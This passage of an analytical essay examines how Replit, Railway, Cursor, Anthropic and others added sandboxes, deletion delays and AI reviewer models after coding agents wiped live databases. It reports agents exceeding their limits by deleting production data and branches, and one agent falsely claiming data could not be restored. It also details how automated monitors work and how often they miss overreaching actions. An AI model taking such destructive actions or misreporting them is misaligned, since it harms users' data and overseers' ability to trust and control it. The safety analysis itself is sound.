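| Early July 2025 | Replit tests separate development and live databases | Users wanted to update live apps safely | No |
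| Late July 2025 | Replit starts rolling the separation out | To prevent another deletion like Lemkin's | Yes |
| October 2025 | Anthropic adds an optional sandbox to Claude Code | Attacks, approval fatigue and autonomy | No |
| Late 2025 | Cursor 2.0 runs agents' commands in a sandbox by default on Macs | Users' permission lists were too broad, and prompts interrupted work | No |
| March 2026 | Anthropic introduces auto mode | A safer alternative to skipping prompts | No |
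| By May 1, 2026 | Railway delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours | An agent had deleted a customer's live database | Yes |
| May 29, 2026 | Cursor introduces Auto-review | Approval fatigue and autonomy | No |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic starts making auto mode the default on several plans | Users approved prompts out of habit, and agents could run for longer | No |

### Replit: a change already in testing

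After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that Replit had begun separating development and live databases automatically "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). He also promised better backups and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, Masad announced these measures within 72 hours.

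But Replit had been testing separate databases before the deletion. In a forum thread titled *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the maker of an online basketball game asked how to release updates without damaging games in progress. Other users had the same problem, and someone replied that Vic Kim of Replit was testing a database split, with a link to her post on X. The post's ID number encodes its date, July 2, 2025, about two weeks before Lemkin lost his data.

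Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the deletion "prompted the shift". It can't have prompted the original idea, although the publicity may well have hastened the release. Replit's launch announcement, which the news aggregator PulseAugur copied, instead attributes the change to users' difficulty testing and releasing updates safely with a single database.

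The mishap more convincingly explains a smaller change. On August 1, Replit (2025) announced that its agent now had access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr attributes the agent's false claim that the database couldn't be restored partly to its lack of that access. The release note also announced a clearer display of development and live databases. It describes both changes as general improvements and doesn't mention Lemkin.

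According to Replit's current documentation, a developer or the agent works on an app using a development database, while the published app uses a separate live one. Ordinary development therefore doesn't directly change customers' data. Rolling back the agent's work restores the code and the development database but leaves the live data unchanged, which has its own recovery tools.

SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze. The separation of production and development databases has annoyed some users. One, in *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, accepted the reasons for it but asked to go back to the old way.

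### Railway: the same loss before and after a famous case

Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion is the clearest case of a famous mishap changing a product. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab describes a safeguard the company already had, a 48-hour grace period for storage volumes that people deleted through Railway's dashboard. The system marked the volume for deletion, emailed the administrators and restored the volume if someone cancelled in time. Despite the post's jokey title, Abdelwahab blames tools for such accidents and tells readers that the accidents are not "a skill issue".

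The grace period didn't apply to deletions through Railway's API, which other programs use to send it commands. On April 13, 2026, a customer trying to remove one of two conflicting volumes through the API deleted the wrong one. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban asked whether Railway could recover the live data. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that only the dashboard offered a recovery window.

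Eleven days later, an agent deleted PocketOS's database through the same API, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page. Railway recovered that database and extended the 48-hour delay to the API within about a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, gives the agent's deletion as the reason for the change.

The two losses suggest that publicity mattered, because Railway knew about the gap by April 13 and already had a way to close it. But an agent caused the second loss, which also appeared to include the backups and disrupted the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS. Any of these differences could have made the problem seem more urgent. Railway may also have started work on the change after the first report without saying so in the thread.

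Railway had not delayed API deletions sooner because automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out valid commands immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This made sense when someone had written a script to delete a particular volume, but it was riskier when an agent could decide partway through an unrelated task that deletion might help.

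Abdelwahab's account of the backups also differs from Crane's. He says Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. The agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. He admits that the token had far more access than the task needed and that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to choose. The company promised to revisit that.

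6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as demanding instead that destructive operations need a confirmation an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would prevent the deletion. A delay preserves the data, but a business could still go offline until someone notices and restores them.

Abdelwahab compares the deletion to "Son of Anton", an AI in a television comedy that deletes all the code, then explains what his company, Railway, has changed. Earlier experiments suggested that an official body can look flippant if it jokes about a danger. However customers took his tone, Railway still fixed the problem.

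In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum linked to Crane's post and asked what Railway would do. One person replied that they had read the post and added an extra backup to their own project. This is rare direct evidence of someone adopting a safeguard because of a viral mishap, although the account that prompted it was not comic. Another person blamed the user, saying that anyone who didn't leave a key to their live systems in a random file, "like this guy did", should be fine.

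### Cursor: permission lists, sandboxes and Auto-review

Crane also blamed Cursor, but the company has made no known public statement about PocketOS. The company's published reasons for adding safeguards concern how people use permissions.

Cursor used to ask for approval before every terminal command by default. Users could list commands for the agent to run without asking, but Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that these lists had become a problem because even a command that looks harmless can give an agent more power than its user intended. Cursor began running commands in a sandbox, where they can write to the open project and a temporary folder but can't reach the network, instead of asking users to write very detailed lists. It also expected the sandbox to reduce interruptions. Cursor made the sandbox the default on Macs in version 2.0, according to *2.0 · Changelog*, and by February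 2026 it had described versions for Linux and Windows.

Auto-review followed on May 29, 2026, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review*. Cursor immediately runs commands the user has already allowed, and runs others in the sandbox if it can. A small AI model reviews the rest. If an action would run a script, the model can read the script first. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason so that it can try a safer approach before anyone has to step in.

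Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give approval fatigue as one reason for the change. They wanted agents to move freely when the stakes were low and slow down when they were higher. The reviewer blocked about 4% of the actions it checked, and about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how many disasters Auto-review prevents.

### Anthropic: the sandbox and auto mode

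Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the current working folder, and its internet traffic passes through a program that checks whether each site is allowed. The same limits apply to any programs the command starts.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions unwanted file deletion at the start, as an example of what prompt injection might cause, and doesn't refer to any famous accident. Its other reasons for sandboxing are approval fatigue and letting Claude work more independently. A summary of the post, *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), adds that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox would protect someone's files equally well whether they installed it to avoid those prompts or out of fear.

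Even with the sandbox, many users still had to choose between constant prompts and none at all. Anthropic launched auto mode, a middle option, on March 24, 2026. It lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project without review. Shell commands and most other actions go to a reviewing model, which first makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to prompt the user.

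The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. An agent's friendly or apologetic wording, which might make a person more lenient, therefore has no effect on the reviewer.

Anthropic's engineers used cases from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, rather than famous mishaps, to decide what auto mode should block. In one case, an agent deleted branches from a shared code repository after misunderstanding an instruction. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. A vendor with such records can learn from accidents that the public never hears or jokes about.

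In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

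If auto mode does let 17% of such actions through, a developer who would refuse more than 83% of them is safer reviewing them by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for people who check every action carefully. Most users check far less carefully, which was Anthropic's main argument for making auto mode the default in August.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic treats this as evidence that auto mode prevents harm. It may be, but users chose their own mode. If people who preferred manual approval worked on live systems more often, their sessions would have had a higher rate of such actions in either mode.

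### Other defaults, and how many people use them

Other products have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's Codex already restricts files and network access by default, and it too offers an automated reviewer. The code editor Zed now runs its agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default. They can't write outside the project, change the folder that holds its Git history or use the network. The agent can ask to lift some of these restrictions, but not the one on the Git folder. That restriction would help in a case like Craig's, where the script also damaged the Git folder. Like Claude Code's sandbox, Zed's works on Windows only through WSL.

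Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, uses both humor and fear to sell sandboxes. On one page, Docker promises that people can run agents in "YOLO mode, safely". It argues that a developer who has to approve every action becomes the bottleneck, while one with a sandbox can walk away and come back to finished work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* opens a series about agents' failures and how its product could contain them. Stories of mishaps can therefore help sell a safeguard even to customers who mainly want fewer interruptions.

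Outside Docker's marketing, much of the advice on sandboxes is about attackers. NVIDIA, for example, recommends limiting network access because an attacker might steal passwords and source code from a developer's machine. A sandbox that keeps an intruder's instructions from reaching other systems can also limit the damage from honest mistakes.

It is much easier to find out which safeguards exist than how many people use them:

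- **Replit.** SaaStr reported that the company would move existing apps to separate databases automatically. There is no known count of how many it has moved.
- **Railway.** The delay applies to every volume that holds data, so customers don't have to adopt it.
- **Cursor.** Auto-review is the default for new users, and existing users can switch it on. The company has published no known figure for how many have.
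- **Claude Code's auto mode.** It became the default for new sessions on several plans, except where users had set another. One customer, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 of its employees.
- **Claude Code's sandbox.** Users have to turn it on, and on Linux they may first need to install other software. No known figure shows how many do.

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

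At that pace, it would have risen by about nine points in the nine weeks after the PocketOS deletion. The deletion was one of the year's best-known agent mishaps, but it evidently didn't reverse the trend towards looser permissions, though it may have slowed it. Some people may also have added backups or a sandbox while loosening their rules. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that famous mishaps made users in general much stricter.

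### Joking about a loss and granting more access

In July 2025, the programmer Steve Yegge wrote that one of his favourite things was to give coding agents more and more permissions to see how productive they could become (quoted in Willison, 2025). He joked that he hadn't given them his bank account yet. But he had let one into his live Google Cloud systems, where it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network".

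Yegge understood the danger of running agents without permission checks and accepted it because he wanted the productivity, so a more serious account of his accident would have given him no new information. His account can look like trivialisation because he joked about a real loss and described granting access as a continuing pleasure. But in the same passage he called it "dangerous and stupid" to run agents without those checks, and told readers to do so only if they were willing to take that kind of risk.

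His readers may have remembered the warning, or concluded that an experienced programmer can lose control of his network and laugh it off. He doesn't say in the passage whether he later restricted the agent's access, and nobody has studied how readers responded.

*Agentics*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, describes a similar trade-off, in which developers want agents that are highly autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but in practice can have only two of the three. The post jokes that anyone who chooses autonomy and easy setup will one day find that the agent has destroyed their email inbox. The alternatives it describes are spending a day pressing Enter on prompts or a month building an isolated system.

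People who see the choice this way are already convinced that agents are dangerous, but they need the secure option to take less than a month. A sandbox that is already on, or a reviewer that rarely interrupts, makes working securely easier, so products built mainly for autonomy could still do more for safety than warnings do.

### Whether famous mishaps drove the changes

A safeguard released soon after a mishap was not necessarily a response to it. Cursor introduced Auto-review exactly five weeks after an agent running in Cursor deleted PocketOS's database. But the six famous mishaps described earlier took place over about 17 months, or 74 weeks. The five-week periods after them cover at most 30 of those weeks, so a release on a random date would have up to a 40% chance of falling within one of those periods.

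Cursor was under other strong pressures at the same time. On April 29, 2026, five days after the PocketOS deletion, OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026) described serious flaws that could let attackers run code on developers' machines and steal their credentials. Those flaws would have given Cursor reason to tighten its controls even without the PocketOS deletion. Customers were also complaining about interruptions. Gomes and McPeak mention companies where earlier controls had blocked roughly 40% of agents' actions.

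Some of these products also took a long time to build. Cursor's team had to collect sessions, label 6,122 examples and test its reviewer repeatedly, so it may have started work before the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic introduced auto mode a month before the deletion, and its sandbox several months before auto mode.

The evidence for a direct effect is strong for Railway, moderate for Replit and weak for Anthropic and Cursor. Railway named the mishap, changed the exact command involved and had recently told another customer that the old behaviour was intended. Replit also named the mishap, but it was already testing its main remedy.

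Replit and Railway also each had a specific fault to fix, which a victim had publicly identified. Lemkin complained that his development work and his customers' data shared a database, and Crane complained that one command could delete everything. Either story might have become famous for the agent's ridiculous confession alone, but the companies would then have been embarrassed without learning what to change.

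### What a default does for people who missed the story

Before Railway changed its API, customers who deleted a volume through it could not undo the deletion, however careful they were. After the change, every customer had 48 hours to undo it, whether they had laughed at the PocketOS incident or never heard of it.

Some customers didn't know the safeguard existed. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (August 2026) reports that a volume was still there after every attempt to delete it. Railway's automated reply explained that the deletion had worked and that the volume would disappear at the end of the 48 hours, a period that nobody could shorten. The customer had mistaken the delay for a bug, as had meirelon, who kept repeating the command in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The delay would still have protected them if they had chosen the wrong volume, as antjanlaban did in April.

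A delay like this requires almost nothing of the user until something goes wrong, whereas permission prompts require attention every time. It also works when a developer is in a hurry.

Defaults can't cover everything. Railway can delay the deletion of a volume it hosts, but it can't delay the deletion of a folder on a customer's laptop. Developers can also turn off many defaults, and a vendor can choose a default that suits careless users better than careful ones.

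That last objection came up on Cursor's forum, in a thread titled *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*. A user who had deliberately chosen to approve commands from a list complained that Cursor kept suggesting Auto-review, and argued that it should never be preselected. A staff member replied that Auto-review was safer for most people with that setting, because they clicked "Run" on every command without thinking about the consequences. He accepted that this user was different and said the suggestion could be turned off.
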